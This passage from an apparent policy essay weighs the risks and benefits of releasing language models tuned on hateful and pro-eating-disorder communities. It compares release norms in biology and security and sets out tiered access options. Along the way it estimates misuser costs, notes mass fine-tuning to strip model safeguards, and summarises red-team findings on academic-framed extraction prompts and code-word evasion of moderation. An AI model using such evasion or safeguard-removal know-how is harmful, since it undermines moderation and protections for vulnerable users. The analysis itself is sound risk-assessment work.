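Other measures of rental prices lead to similar cost estimates. For mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 an hour for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones, so the run would cost between $33 and $42. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists an average of $4.77 for the second quarter of 2024, when the same run would have cost $57.

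A misuser who wanted only tweets could spend even less by leaving out the general examples, which made up five-sixths of the training examples for the largest communities. If training time depends on the number of examples, this would cost about $6.

People's time costs far more than computing. The table compares four ways to get a model that writes like a community whose posts are public. The hours are rough assumptions for someone who can program, priced at the $37 an hour that de Kock and colleagues paid their expert annotators.

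| Route | Hours of work | Chip rental for training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect and clean the posts, then train | 24 | $35 | $923 |
| Train on a dataset that is already public | 8 | $35 | $331 |
| Put 250 posts in an ordinary open model's prompt | 3 | none | $111 |
| Download the finished model | 1 | none | $37 |

By this estimate, publishing the model saves a misuser about $890 if they would otherwise have to collect the posts, and about $290 if someone has already published the posts. Chip rental is under 4% of the cost of the longest route, so doubling the rental price would add less than 4% to the total. Skill matters much more, because a person who can't program might need another two weeks of study, or about $3,000 at the same rate, although AI coding tools are probably shrinking that difference.

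Prompting a general model takes few resources but gave a worse imitation in Chu and colleagues' tests, though a misuser may not need a closer match. General models may also refuse, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They also conclude that filtering toxic text out of a model's original training data does not give lasting protection, so a misuser can start from almost any open model.

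Having to spend a few hundred dollars to build a model may stop many casual misusers, though it is only a small obstacle to a determined one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 200 people would like a pro-anorexia chatbot to share with others. Two would spend three days building one, and 30, including those two, would spend an hour downloading one. Publishing the model then adds 28 potential misusers. If a similar model can already be downloaded, those 30 people can use it, and the release adds few or none. A lab should therefore look for existing substitutes before it considers the cost of computing hardware.

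### What would change the estimate

The estimate assumes that anyone can read the posts. It would be very different for a private forum, because a misuser would have to join, perhaps win the moderators' trust, and copy the posts without getting banned, which could take months or fail. If the forum has since closed, the lab may hold the only copy of the posts, and its model may be the only way for outsiders to get text in that community's voice. Members of a private forum may also have written more freely about themselves, which would make any leak of their posts more harmful.

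A very large public archive falls somewhere in between. De Kock and colleagues collected 19.4 million posts, including Stormfront posts going back to 2001. Copying that many at one page a second, with 20 posts a page, would take about 11 days. This would be tedious but not difficult, and someone intending misuse would rarely need so many posts, since Chu and colleagues used at most 10,000 tweets for each community.

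Making an expert word list can cost more than training the model. De Kock and colleagues had specialists judge 3,050 candidate words from each of two forums. At 30 seconds per word, the work would have taken 51 hours and cost about $1,900, more than 50 times the price of Chu and colleagues' training run. But this cost is a poor guide to the harm of releasing the list. Forum members already know the words, so the list mainly helps outsiders, including moderators and people trying to pass as members.

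Withholding the weights achieves less if the lab also publishes its data and code. The first page of Chu and colleagues' paper gives an address for both, although they also said they would share code only on request. A misuser who can download the posts and a working script would spend $331 or less instead of $923.

### Whether the harm must be unique to the model

Kilcher made an early version of the marginal-risk argument in 2022. In the discussion that KCramer started, Kilcher asked for an "actual, concrete instance of harm" caused by GPT-4chan's availability that would not be possible with GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words". According to Fortune (2022), Kilcher complained of asking twice and being "elegantly ignored".

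The request was fair, and critics should have answered it, because anyone who wants to restrict a model should be able to explain what the restriction prevents. One commenter asked what would stop someone from training their own copy, and the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge raised a similar doubt about banning a model made entirely from open parts.

Kilcher's test was too strict because it asked for a harm that was impossible without GPT-4chan. A release can increase harm by making it easier to cause, as Kapoor and colleagues found with sexual images. The swear-word comparison is also weak, because a list of insults can't reply to a stranger's post in a way that passes for human.

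The reply about effort came from a commenter who warned of automated bulk posting and thought GPT-4chan exceptionally prone to toxic text. This reply is strongest for casual misusers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that many of them face a significant barrier when a hosting site removes a model, though motivated people can still find copies. The reply is weak for an organised group that can train its own model, and it becomes much weaker once a close substitute is available.

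Harm can also be diffuse, with no single victim. Thousands of hateful posts may each make a forum slightly worse, and a private chatbot may slightly encourage harmful behavior in many people. Nobody can monitor every downloaded copy, as Casper and colleagues note, so this kind of harm is hard to measure. That makes the reply plausible, particularly for eating disorders, but hard to disprove. Critics who rely on it should say what evidence would change their minds, such as a comparison of how people feel and behave after using the tuned model and an ordinary one.

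A lack of reported harm soon after a release also proves little. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 50% chance that its model will lead to serious misuse within a year, and a 20% chance that anyone would trace such misuse to the model. If no misuse has been traced to the model after a year, the lab should still put the chance that it occurred at 44%. If people were watching closely enough to notice 80% of cases, that figure would fall to 17%. Kilcher asked for an example of harm within days of the release, when the lack of one was almost no evidence of safety. It would be much better evidence now, more than four years later, if researchers had been looking for misuse of the copies.

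### What moderators gain

Oakden-Rayner, who favored vetted access to GPT-4chan, told Motherboard in a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database that open science "must be balanced against potential harm". Doing so requires estimating the benefit as strictly as the harm. The best evidence on the benefit comes from de Kock and colleagues' study of Incels and Stormfront, which tested eight models on six tasks.

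The researchers used software to find words whose usage suggested a close link to each forum. Sociologists with doctoral-level expertise then read examples and decided which words would suggest that a writer belonged to the community. They accepted 1,401 words from Incels and 399 from Stormfront. Only one expert labelled each full list, but in a pilot of 50 words per forum, the experts agreed well with one of the researchers (Cohen's kappa of 0.76 and 0.79).

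Three of the tasks tested general models with no extra training. Seven models judged whether a word was in-group language and identified such words in posts. Llama 3.3 was the best at judging single words, with F1 scores of 80.0 out of 100 for Incels and 64.4 for Stormfront. Part of the difference arises because incels build words from the same few parts, such as "-cel" and "-maxx". When the researchers removed words with the most common parts, the best Incels score fell to 71.0.

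In the third task, Llama 3.3 defined in-group words and the experts graded its definitions. When the prompt contained only the word and a short explanation of in-group language, 44.7% of its Incels definitions were correct. With ten posts that used the word added, it got 90.3% right. This longer prompt also named the forum and explained the research, so the posts don't account for the whole improvement. Stormfront definitions reached only 73.5%, probably because that forum uses more acronyms and symbols, whose meaning is harder to guess from context. The tests of general models cost $154 in fees in total.

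This is a large benefit, but it needs no community-tuned weights. A moderator can get it from an ordinary model and ten posts.

The other three tasks did use further training. De Kock and colleagues trained XLM-T, a model already trained on multilingual social media posts, to fill in missing words in about nine million posts from each forum. They then trained it to sort posts by how urgently someone should intervene, by level of radicalisation, and by whether they contained hate speech. For the first two tasks, they tried posts from Incels, Stormfront and both together, each with four combinations of sorting tasks, which gave 12 results for each test and language.

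| Test | Best change in F1 (points) | Average of the 12 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Need for intervention, English | +4.4 | +2.4 |
| Level of radicalisation, English | +5.2 | +3.1 |
| Need for intervention, French | +3.2 | −0.3 |
| Level of radicalisation, French | +0.8 | −0.8 |

The gain of about five points is the largest of 12. A team that could not try every combination should expect a gain closer to three points in English and none in French. In English, Stormfront posts improved detection of hate speech aimed at immigrants by 1.1 points, and Incels posts did the same for hate speech aimed at women.

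The best radicalisation result came from training on incel posts, even though the test posts were mostly jihadist and far-right. Extremist communities may share enough language for one model to help with several of them, in which case moderators would not need a separate model for every forum.

XLM-T is also an encoder, a type of model that turns text into numbers that can be used to classify it. It can guess a missing word but isn't designed to write posts. The study is therefore a reasonable argument for sharing a classifier. It provides no evidence that moderators need a generator, so the case for releasing one has to come from social science.

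### Who needs the weights

Most people who would benefit from a community-tuned model could manage with less than the weights.

| User | Purpose | Least access that would do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator | Understand a coded post | An ordinary model with example posts |
| Platform | Flag posts for review | Scores from a hosted classifier |
| Social scientist | Check a published comparison | The model's outputs |
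| Social scientist | Ask the model new questions | A hosted model |
| Privacy or safety researcher | Test for leaks or study how the model works | The weights, with the base model |

One exception is a platform that legally can't send users' private messages to an outside server and so needs a classifier it can run itself. Kapoor and colleagues count this kind of local use among the main benefits of open models. They also mention a study that used models without safety filters to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech, which would have been impossible with most closed models. But social scientists can do that kind of research on a hosted community-tuned model if the lab leaves filters off for approved users.

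The materials needed for replication depend on the claim. To check whether Chu and colleagues' generated tweets resemble real ones, another team needs only the tweets. To repeat the eating-disorder questionnaire, it must be able to query the model. To find out whether the training method works in general, it should train a new model, because the old weights would carry over any quirks of that one run. Hosted access has a serious weakness for replication, because a lab may shut the server down when its funding ends. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies already undermine reproducibility by retiring closed models, so a lab that hosts its model should at least keep the exact weights.

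If a misuser can rebuild a model for about $900, so can a university team, and withholding the weights costs each of them about the same. A lab cannot argue both that the release adds no risk because anyone can make the model cheaply and that science badly needs the release. One useful difference between the two groups is that a university team can identify itself and ask for a copy.

Withholding has greater drawbacks for datasets and word lists. If de Kock and colleagues shared nothing, every new team would have to pay experts to read the same hateful posts, and they warn that repeated exposure can cause psychological harm. They share their resources only with verified researchers, which avoids much of that duplication. Delaying release also makes a word list less useful to moderators, because slang changes.

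The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that open weights let people with few resources adapt a model to a minority language. That is a strong reason to release general models, but the French results suggest that weights tuned on English-language forums would help other languages much less.

The results for Danish are similar. Adl Zarabi and colleagues used a dataset of only 3,289 posts, 425 of them offensive. When half the test posts were offensive, some ordinary open models, suitably prompted, beat all three of the smaller fine-tuned models used for comparison. Those were weak competitors, since the best of them scored 0.66 by labelling every post offensive. A little fine-tuning on Danish posts then helped considerably. Danish moderators would probably gain more from another few thousand labelled Danish posts, and code showing how to use them, than from a model that imitates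 the writing of American incels.

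## What other fields do with research that could be misused

Biologists and security researchers had customs for sharing risky work long before language models could write convincing prose. AI researchers usually published everything, so OpenAI surprised many of them in February 2019 when it announced GPT-2 but held back the larger versions. AI labs have since borrowed practices from both fields. But a model trained on a harmful online community differs from a pathogen or a software flaw in several ways, so some of these practices suit it badly.

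### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes and spread their release over nine months, as Solaiman and colleagues describe. It feared that people would use the larger models to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media.

| Month in 2019 | Size released (parameters) | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper and a blog post |
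| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and code for a stronger detector |

OpenAI wanted to use what it learned from releasing each model size to decide whether to release the next, and to give the public time to become more sceptical of what they read. Meanwhile, four academic partners studied the models. Cornell tested whether readers believed the text, the University of Oregon looked for bias, the University of Texas at Austin tried to detect text from fine-tuned versions, and the Middlebury Institute ran its experiment on fine-tuning the models with extremist text.

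OpenAI's partners could sign an agreement and receive a copy of the model, use a secure interface that gave them samples of text, or do both. The agreement limited each partner to a list of approved uses and barred it from passing the model on. Partners had to report on their work every four weeks and send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. The agreement tightly limited OpenAI's liability and left the partner's unlimited, a term many universities would probably refuse.

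In Cornell's tests, readers judged hand-picked fake news from the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 model credible about 66% of the time. The rate was about 75% for the two larger models, close to that for real New York Times articles. Most of GPT-2's ability to convince readers was therefore already publicly available by August.

"Defending Against Neural Fake News", which introduced the news detector GROVER, argued for releasing large generators because a generator is best at detecting its own text. OpenAI, however, found that RoBERTa, a model not designed to write, detected GPT-2's text better than a GPT-2 model of similar size did, with about 95% accuracy on text from the largest version. Defenders therefore needed the generator less than the GROVER paper had supposed. Similarly, defenders who have a laboratory's classifier for a harmful community may have less need of its generator.

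OpenAI also found sharing laborious because every agreement took detailed negotiation, and each new partner raised the chance of a leak. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them several models on the same terms. They also regretted that they could rarely find out how close other groups were to building a copy.

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that language researchers mostly reacted badly to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model, saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. In Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, Sam Bowman of New York University called the decision a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise" that slowed researchers down without any real long-term gain in safety. The magazine The Gradient published both sides. *OpenAI: Please Open Source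 Your Language Model* argued that suppressing access makes sense only for certain dangerous technologies, and that GPT-2 was not one of them. The reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, rejected the common view that access to AI is good in itself.

Other people were already copying GPT-2. CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, from a Georgetown University research centre, recounts how Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced a replica and planned to publish it in defiance of OpenAI. He changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two students at Brown University published their own replica in August, partly to show that it could be done. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought such copies had made withholding the model pointless, while Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI,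 whose members included OpenAI, called staged release "a useful experiment".

Eckersley's description seems right. OpenAI and its partners learned a good deal from the delay, but there is little evidence that it protected anyone. OpenAI saw no serious misuse, and nobody can tell whether releasing everything in February would have led to more misuse.

Releasing a model in stages, from smallest to largest, makes little sense for a community-tuned model. Most labs train only one size, and a smaller version would write the same slurs. A lab could still form partnerships by letting a few clinicians or moderators work with the model first, giving them specific questions to answer, and deciding on wider access after seeing their results.

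### Dangerous knowledge in biology and chemistry

Some developers remove hazardous biology from a model's training data so that misusers have nothing to recover. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, this is one of the most durable protections available for open weights. Models trained on filtered data resist later attempts to teach them the dangerous material far better than models patched after training, and they do just as well on unrelated tasks. By contrast, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone the effects of leading methods for making a trained model "unlearn" something. But a user can still supply the filtered information through a search tool, and researchers do not yet know which texts give a model which abilities.

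Filtering can't do the same for a community-tuned model, because the lab adds the harmful text on purpose. Filtering the base model would not help much either, since Chu and colleagues needed only 3,000 to 10,000 tweets to teach Llama 3 to write like a community's members. A lab could still leave out the most dangerous posts, such as instructions for purging or for an attack, but the model would then give such advice less often than members do. That may hardly matter for a study of political attitudes on an extremist forum, but it would spoil a study of how dieting tips spread.

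The best-known case of withholding research details comes from drug discovery. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues described software that proposed new molecules and penalized toxic ones. As a test, they reversed the scoring to reward toxicity. The software proposed about 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers reported the experiment without publishing the molecules, and suggested that developers offer such models through a server and share code and data on request.

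Turning a list of toxic molecules into a weapon takes several steps, including making the substance, which requires skill, equipment and controlled chemicals. Governments therefore have other chances to intervene. A hateful post is ready to use as soon as a model writes it, which is a reason to control text generators more strictly. But people can write hateful posts themselves, and that is a stronger reason to control the models less strictly. The suggested server would also work well for language models, since it would let researchers query a model without holding the weights.

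*BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) shows how to divide risky material into parts. It is a set of 480 prompts designed to draw dangerous biomedical information out of chatbots. Zhu and colleagues graded 2,400 answers from five AI systems on a four-level scale and set a release rule for each level.

| Level | What the answer contains | Release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A refusal | Generally public after routine screening |
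| 1 | General concepts | Generally public after routine screening |
| 2 | Relevant materials, quantities or some of the steps | Public, with details removed where necessary |
| 3 | A complete procedure | Withheld from public release |

Based on the published rates, about 64% of the answers fall in the two lowest levels, 34% in level 2 and 2% in level 3. The public can also get the scoring code, the overall results and versions of the prompts with the dangerous details replaced by placeholders. People who want the restricted material must state their purpose, institution and plan for handling the data, and agree not to pass the material on. They may receive only the part they need. The policy dates from July 2026, so it has no track record yet.

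A lab could grade a community-tuned model's outputs in a similar way. It might publish posts that express a community's attitudes, remove calorie limits and target weights from others, and withhold complete fasting plans. This works less well for hate speech, where the whole message is often harmful and removing details would not make it safe.

*BioDisclose* also reports that prompts presented as academic work were the most effective, drawing detailed answers 43% of the time. Chatbots are easier to fool than a careful reviewer, but a scholarly-sounding purpose is very easy to invent, so a lab that plans to share material with researchers should check any purpose it asks applicants to give.

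### Disclosure and early access in security

Security researchers who find a flaw in a product usually tell its maker before they tell the public, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The researchers and the maker agree on a timetable, the maker prepares a fix, and the announcement explains how users can protect themselves. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, explain the need for this by citing the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers exploited more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. If the maker has gone out of business, researchers can tell an emergency response team or a trusted group instead.

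The practice is well established, and companies often pay people who report flaws. Security researchers have largely rejected relying on secrecy, because secrets are hard to keep and give users a false sense of safety.

Coordinated disclosure assumes that someone is responsible for a flaw and can fix it. A pro-eating-disorder generator is working as its makers intended, and no company can issue a patch that stops people from writing such posts. But the practice does fit when a lab's tests show that a moderation tool misses most of the model's harmful posts. The lab can then send examples to the tool's operator and wait a few months before publishing. The fix would help, though perhaps only for a while, because communities keep changing the terms they use.

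Security researchers also try to limit harm while a study is under way. Lent and colleagues cite a project that scanned Ukrainian infrastructure for weaknesses during the war with Russia. Its researchers took care not to interrupt traffic, let users opt out, and worked with a non-governmental organisation to inform the Ukrainian authorities before publishing. A lab studying an eating-disorder forum could also let the forum's members opt out. On a violent extremist forum, though, announcing the study to offer an opt-out might expose the researchers to harassment.

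Some AI companies now give defenders early access to a model so that they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. Zhang reports that Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public because of its cybersecurity abilities and restricted access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The Chinese developer Z.AI also had vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, but it then gave other users access through a server and finally published the full weights. Early access may not be enough because, as Zhang points out, an attacker needs only one success while a defender has to guard against every line of attack.

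The defenders against harmful communities are moderators, platform safety teams and clinicians. Early access to a word list or classifier would let them update their filters before community members learn what researchers know. A generator would be less useful to them, except as a source of test posts.

A head start lasts only while few others can build the same thing. Free software and published instructions exist for fine-tuning a model on forum posts, so a lab that studies harmful communities rarely has a secret technique, though its data may be worth protecting.

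### What conferences require of authors

Academic authors are more likely to meet these questions on a conference form than in a company's release plan. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, makes authors state on a checklist whether their paper describes safeguards "for responsible release of data or models that have a high risk for misuse". They answer yes, no or not applicable, and add a short justification. The checklist's examples are pretrained language models, image generators and scraped datasets, so a project like that of Chu and colleagues would qualify on two counts.

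Under the guidelines, authors should provide safeguards that allow "controlled use", such as usage guidelines, access restrictions or safety filters. The guidelines describe this as difficult and encourage a good-faith effort. Their only specific advice on scraped data is that authors explain how they avoided releasing unsafe images, which doesn't help with forum posts. The checklist also allows authors to limit a model to registered users, provided that other researchers have some way to reproduce or verify the results. A lab can therefore withhold its weights and still meet the rules.

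However, authors only have to describe their safeguards, not show that they work. Two papers that answered yes show how much the safeguards can vary. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) relies on a description of acceptable uses in its documentation. That may be adequate for its models, but anyone who wanted to misuse them could ignore the description.

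The other paper, *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, by Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), is much closer to the subject of harmful communities. They studied how people disguise posts to get past moderation. They disguised each of 20 false statements about COVID-19 in seven ways at five levels, which made 700 test items. For GPT-4o-mini, replacing an average of 2.7 words with code words was enough to get half of the statements past detection, while paraphrasing took 4.4.

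Fillies and colleagues share their data and code only with verified researchers who have a documented safety purpose. They used invented sentences instead of real posts and left out the instructions for the disguises that best evaded detection. The published paper still shows which kinds of disguise work better than others, so misusers and moderators can both learn its main lesson. But the restriction at least keeps misusers from getting a ready-made collection.

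Authors who answered "not applicable" gave several reasons. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) only analyses models that were already public. *Attention-Discounted Adaptive Sampler for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) presents a new way of generating text and attributes any misuse risk to the underlying models. Both reasons are reasonable, but the second would not apply to a community-tuned model, because fine-tuning changes what the base model writes.

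*SLAM* (2026) describes its released files, which include detection code, as "defensive in nature". This is less convincing as a general reason for release, since people can use a detector to test whether they have evaded it. A lab releasing a classifier for coded hate speech should address this risk properly, even though its purpose is defensive.

Chu and colleagues published at a conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which has its own Responsible NLP Research checklist. (NLP, natural language processing, is the study of how computers handle human language.) Authors must indicate whether they discussed the risks of their work, what use they intend for anything they release, and how they checked their data for offensive content and identifying details. These questions cover the problem with forum data quite well, but they don't address who should receive the model.

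Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Thorny Roses*, designed a short dual-use checklist to add to such forms. Lent and colleagues reproduce three of its questions, which ask whether anyone could use the work:

- for military purposes;
- to harm or oppress people, particularly marginalised groups;
- to manipulate people deliberately, for instance by spreading disinformation.

Lent and colleagues object that security researchers will usually have to answer yes to all three. Someone building a white-supremacist or incel generator would have to answer yes to at least the last two. Questions that always get the same answer can't separate a careful release from a careless one, though answering them may still make authors think. They would be more useful if authors also had to explain what they are withholding and who can still get it.

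The definition that Kaffee and colleagues use for the checklist also leaves a gap. It covers only malicious reuse of work whose makers intended no harm, and excludes unintended side effects. It would not cover a keto-diet model that gives a well-meaning user dangerous advice.

### How often researchers discuss misuse

Kaffee and colleagues based their checklist on a survey of people who work on language technology. The survey ran from April to June 2022, overlapping with the GPT-4chan release. Of the 256 people who started it, 48 finished. Among those 48, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. When asked how they prevented misuse, 32% said they did nothing, which was the most common answer, and 23% said they tried to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse. Only 37.5% felt positive about the support their institution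 gave them.

The percentages are rough because the survey drew so few replies, nearly all from Europe and North America. People who care about misuse were also probably more likely to finish it, so the true level of concern may be lower. Respondents mostly considered misuse when planning a project or writing it up, and less after submitting the paper. Kaffee and colleagues note that harms are often easier to identify after the model or dataset exists, so a lab should repeat its assessment when it has something to test.

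Lent and colleagues reviewed 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on attacks against language models and defences against them. Of these, 41 did not discuss ethics, and 37% mentioned possible misuse. None reported coordinated disclosure. Some researchers who worked on defences believed that nobody could misuse their work, while others warned that attackers could study a defence to get round it.

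These figures are striking because the papers are about attacks, where misuse is an obvious concern. They may exaggerate the neglect, since authors can think about misuse or contact a company without saying so in the paper. Many of the papers also attacked old or purpose-built models, so there was little reason to notify anyone. Still, the review suggests that a lab can't count on peer reviewers to raise the question of misuse.

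More than a third of the papers had no usable public code. Lent and colleagues treat this as a failing, because defenders then have to rebuild an attack before they can test their defenses against it. Withholding by default can therefore also do harm, especially when nobody has decided who should get access.

### Tiered release of open weights

Recent proposals for general-purpose models replace the choice between open and closed release with several levels of access. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) recommends open release for most models. If a very capable model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, Özcan and colleagues suggest letting verified researchers download it, following the example of medical data schemes. Other researchers could use a sandbox, a closed environment where they can experiment with the model without getting the weights.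 Özcan and colleagues doubt that licences alone prevent misuse, citing reports that people had used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish a green-zone model's weights in full if altered copies would also be acceptably safe. A yellow-zone model needs restrictions, such as staged release, access for vetted researchers or a hosted service. A red-zone model stays unreleased until its developers have reassessed it. The framework's example of a cautious release is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3, so the example is not independent evidence that the approach works.

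Neither proposal was written for small models tuned on a community's posts. The red zone covers dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and large-scale manipulation, and the framework recommends only light checks for models much less capable than the leading ones. An eight-billion-parameter model that generates incel posts would probably be rated green, because it can't do anything that experts on catastrophic risk worry about. A lab would have to set its own thresholds, for instance by having clinicians decide how much dangerous advice is too much.

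Much of the framework also concerns safeguards that survive when someone alters the weights. A faithful community-tuned model has few safeguards to remove, so its makers can skip that problem and concentrate on access. The yellow-zone options suit them well, and so does a recommendation in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) that developers record which protections they considered and why they chose the ones they did. The profile also accepts that developers may leave sensitive details out of public documents, especially if auditors can see those details, and any lab has the resources to do both.

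### Why hateful text is a different problem

Restrictions in biology and chemistry are meant to keep dangerous knowledge rare. Few people know how to make a nerve agent, and someone who can't find out may have to give up. But almost anyone can already write a racist post or urge a stranger to skip meals, so withholding a model can only make it harder to produce such messages in bulk or in a convincing insider's voice. One determined person getting past a restriction would be disastrous if it controlled access to a pathogen, but usually not if it controlled access to a model that writes like a forum member. A lab should therefore judge a restriction on such a model mainly by how many casual misusers it would deter.

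The harm is also usually diffuse, whereas a cyberattack or a poisoning is an event that investigators can try to trace. With GPT-2, OpenAI watched for misuse and released more when it found little. A lab can't rely on that approach here, because it would probably find little whether or not the model was doing harm. Tests and expert review before release are a better guide.

Copying a model is also easy. Students at Brown published a replica of GPT-2 about six months after OpenAI delayed its release. A model tuned on a community's posts takes only hours to copy, so withholding its weights for a few months does little to stop someone who has the skill and those posts.

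A lab can't recall released weights once people have downloaded them, whether the model designs proteins or imitates incels. It can open a restricted model later, so unclear evidence favours starting with narrow access. The drawback is that moderators have to wait while coded terms go out of date, so the lab should set a review date when it decides to restrict access.

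## Choosing what to release and on what terms

A lab has six main ways to share a community-tuned model that fall between publishing everything and keeping everything private. It can approve download requests automatically, review them manually, send files to people who sign an agreement, let researchers use the model in a secure environment, answer queries through a server, or publish only text the model has written. It can also release components on different terms, such as publishing the code but withholding the weights.

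### From open download to full withholding

Irene Solaiman, lead author of OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2, later described release as a "gradient" that runs from fully closed models, through staged release, hosted access and downloadable weights, to fully open ones. The gradient covers what a developer makes available, but *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that availability is a poor guide to benefit or harm, because people also need the means to use what they receive. It sorts those means into resources (mainly hardware and money), technical usability, and utility, which includes the languages a model can handle.

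Most people lack the hardware to run the largest open models. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 405B needs at least $200,000 worth of graphics chips. They also estimate that running a model takes about 20% more memory than its weights occupy. An eight-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 19 gigabytes at the usual precision. A heavily compressed copy needs about 5, which many home computers have, so hardware won't keep many people from using a community-tuned model of that size.

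Lack of skill is a bigger obstacle, but a simple interface removes it. *Beyond Release* gives the example of deepfake apps built on image models. People, including minors, have used these apps to make intimate images of adults and minors without their consent. A public chat page for a pro-eating-disorder model could likewise reach people who lack the skill to run the model themselves.

The third column of the table lists what the lab finds out or gets in writing but cannot control.

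| Option | What it prevents | What it only records | What it costs users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open download | Nothing | Number of downloads | Nothing |
| Automatic gate | Downloads without an account | A name and a promise, either possibly false | A few minutes and some privacy |
| Manual gate | Downloads by people the lab rejects | The purpose each applicant gave | Days of waiting, or a refusal |
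| Signed agreement | Downloads by people whose institution won't sign | Promises about use, storage and sharing | Weeks of legal review |
| Secure environment | Taking the weights away | What users did in each session | Slow checks on results and a limited choice of tools |
| Hosted queries | Copying or altering the weights; use after a ban | Questions and answers, but not where the answers go | No view of the model's workings; reliance on the lab's server |
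| Outputs only | Asking the model for new text | Number of downloads | No new questions |
| Full withholding | All outside use of the lab's copy | Nothing | Rebuilding the model or going without |

An automatic gate will let in anyone willing to type a false purpose. It still gives the lab a list of accounts to warn if it finds a fault, and it makes it harder for users to claim they never saw the conditions. A signed agreement is more useful, mainly because a university that has signed one can discipline its own staff.

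An open download, either kind of gate and a signed agreement all put the weights on someone else's computer. A secure environment keeps them under the lab's control. National statistics offices already run such environments for confidential records. Approved researchers analyse the records on the office's system, and staff check the results before releasing them. A lab could let researchers examine a model's internal calculations in the same way. Özcan and colleagues proposed a similar sandbox for more powerful models.

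Hosting a model keeps its weights in the lab, but a patient user can still copy much of what it has learned by training another model on its output. Chu and colleagues trained each of their models on no more than 10,000 tweets. A user who can generate 200 posts a day would have 10,000 in 50 days. A limit of 200 a week would extend that to almost a year.

Publishing a model's outputs carries the same risk. Chu and colleagues had each model write 27,000 tweets before filtering. A lab that published them all would release more posts than the model was trained on, though probably less faithful ones. A few hundred would be enough to show readers how good the imitation is, but too few to be much use for training.

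Labs may also want to filter what a hosted model returns. Solaiman and colleagues warn that an interface can hide such filters from users, who may then misjudge the model. If a lab removed generated posts about purging without telling users, a researcher might report that the community rarely discusses purging.

### What published studies chose

Three earlier projects chose very different terms. HateBERT, by Caselli and colleagues (2021), is a version of Google's BERT trained further on about 1.5 million comments from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse. Both the model and the comments are public. HateBERT is an encoder, so it is poorly suited to writing posts, but anyone can train a text-generating model on the comments.

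For ToxiGen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to generate about 274,000 toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups. They published their code and trained classifiers but released the statements only through an access form. Jin and colleagues (2023) trained DarkBERT, another encoder, on pages from the dark web. They masked identifying details before training and share the model on request for non-commercial research. They were more cautious than HateBERT's makers were with a similar model, perhaps because the dark web holds more criminal material and stolen personal data.

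Two recent projects combine a restriction with an open licence. In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) built U-PLEAD, a set of about 364,000 invented posts that pair insults and targets evenly. They wanted to stop a classifier from learning, for example, that comparing people to terrorists is an insult only when the people are Muslims. In *ALTO*, Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026) collected and labelled 3,022 posts in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili to help detect online abuse of women, and trained classifiers on these posts.

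| Study | Data | Code | Trained models | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Public address given; generated tweets on inquiry | Public address given, but also "upon request" | No terms stated | Legitimate research purpose |
| de Kock and colleagues | On request | No terms stated; prompts and settings in the paper | On request | Verified researcher and a memorandum of understanding |
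| Calabrese and colleagues | On request | On request | On request | Declaration of intent; non-commercial Creative Commons licence |
| Fillies and colleagues | On request | On request | None trained | Documented safety purpose and a commitment to handle the data properly |
| Graham and colleagues | Public | Public | Withheld | No application needed |
| Zhang and colleagues | Behind a gate, without posts that expose personal details | No terms stated; labelling scheme and search terms public | Released | Agreement to the intended use; Creative Commons licence |

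Work on ordinary offensive language is usually more open. For example, Adl Zarabi and colleagues put their code, settings and data splits for Danish on GitHub.

Chu and colleagues' terms contradict each other on the code and are ambiguous about what "data" covers. It could mean the members' tweets, the tweets' ID numbers or only the generated text, and these carry very different risks. A lab can avoid this confusion by listing every component and its terms in one place, and checking the list against its repository before publishing the paper.

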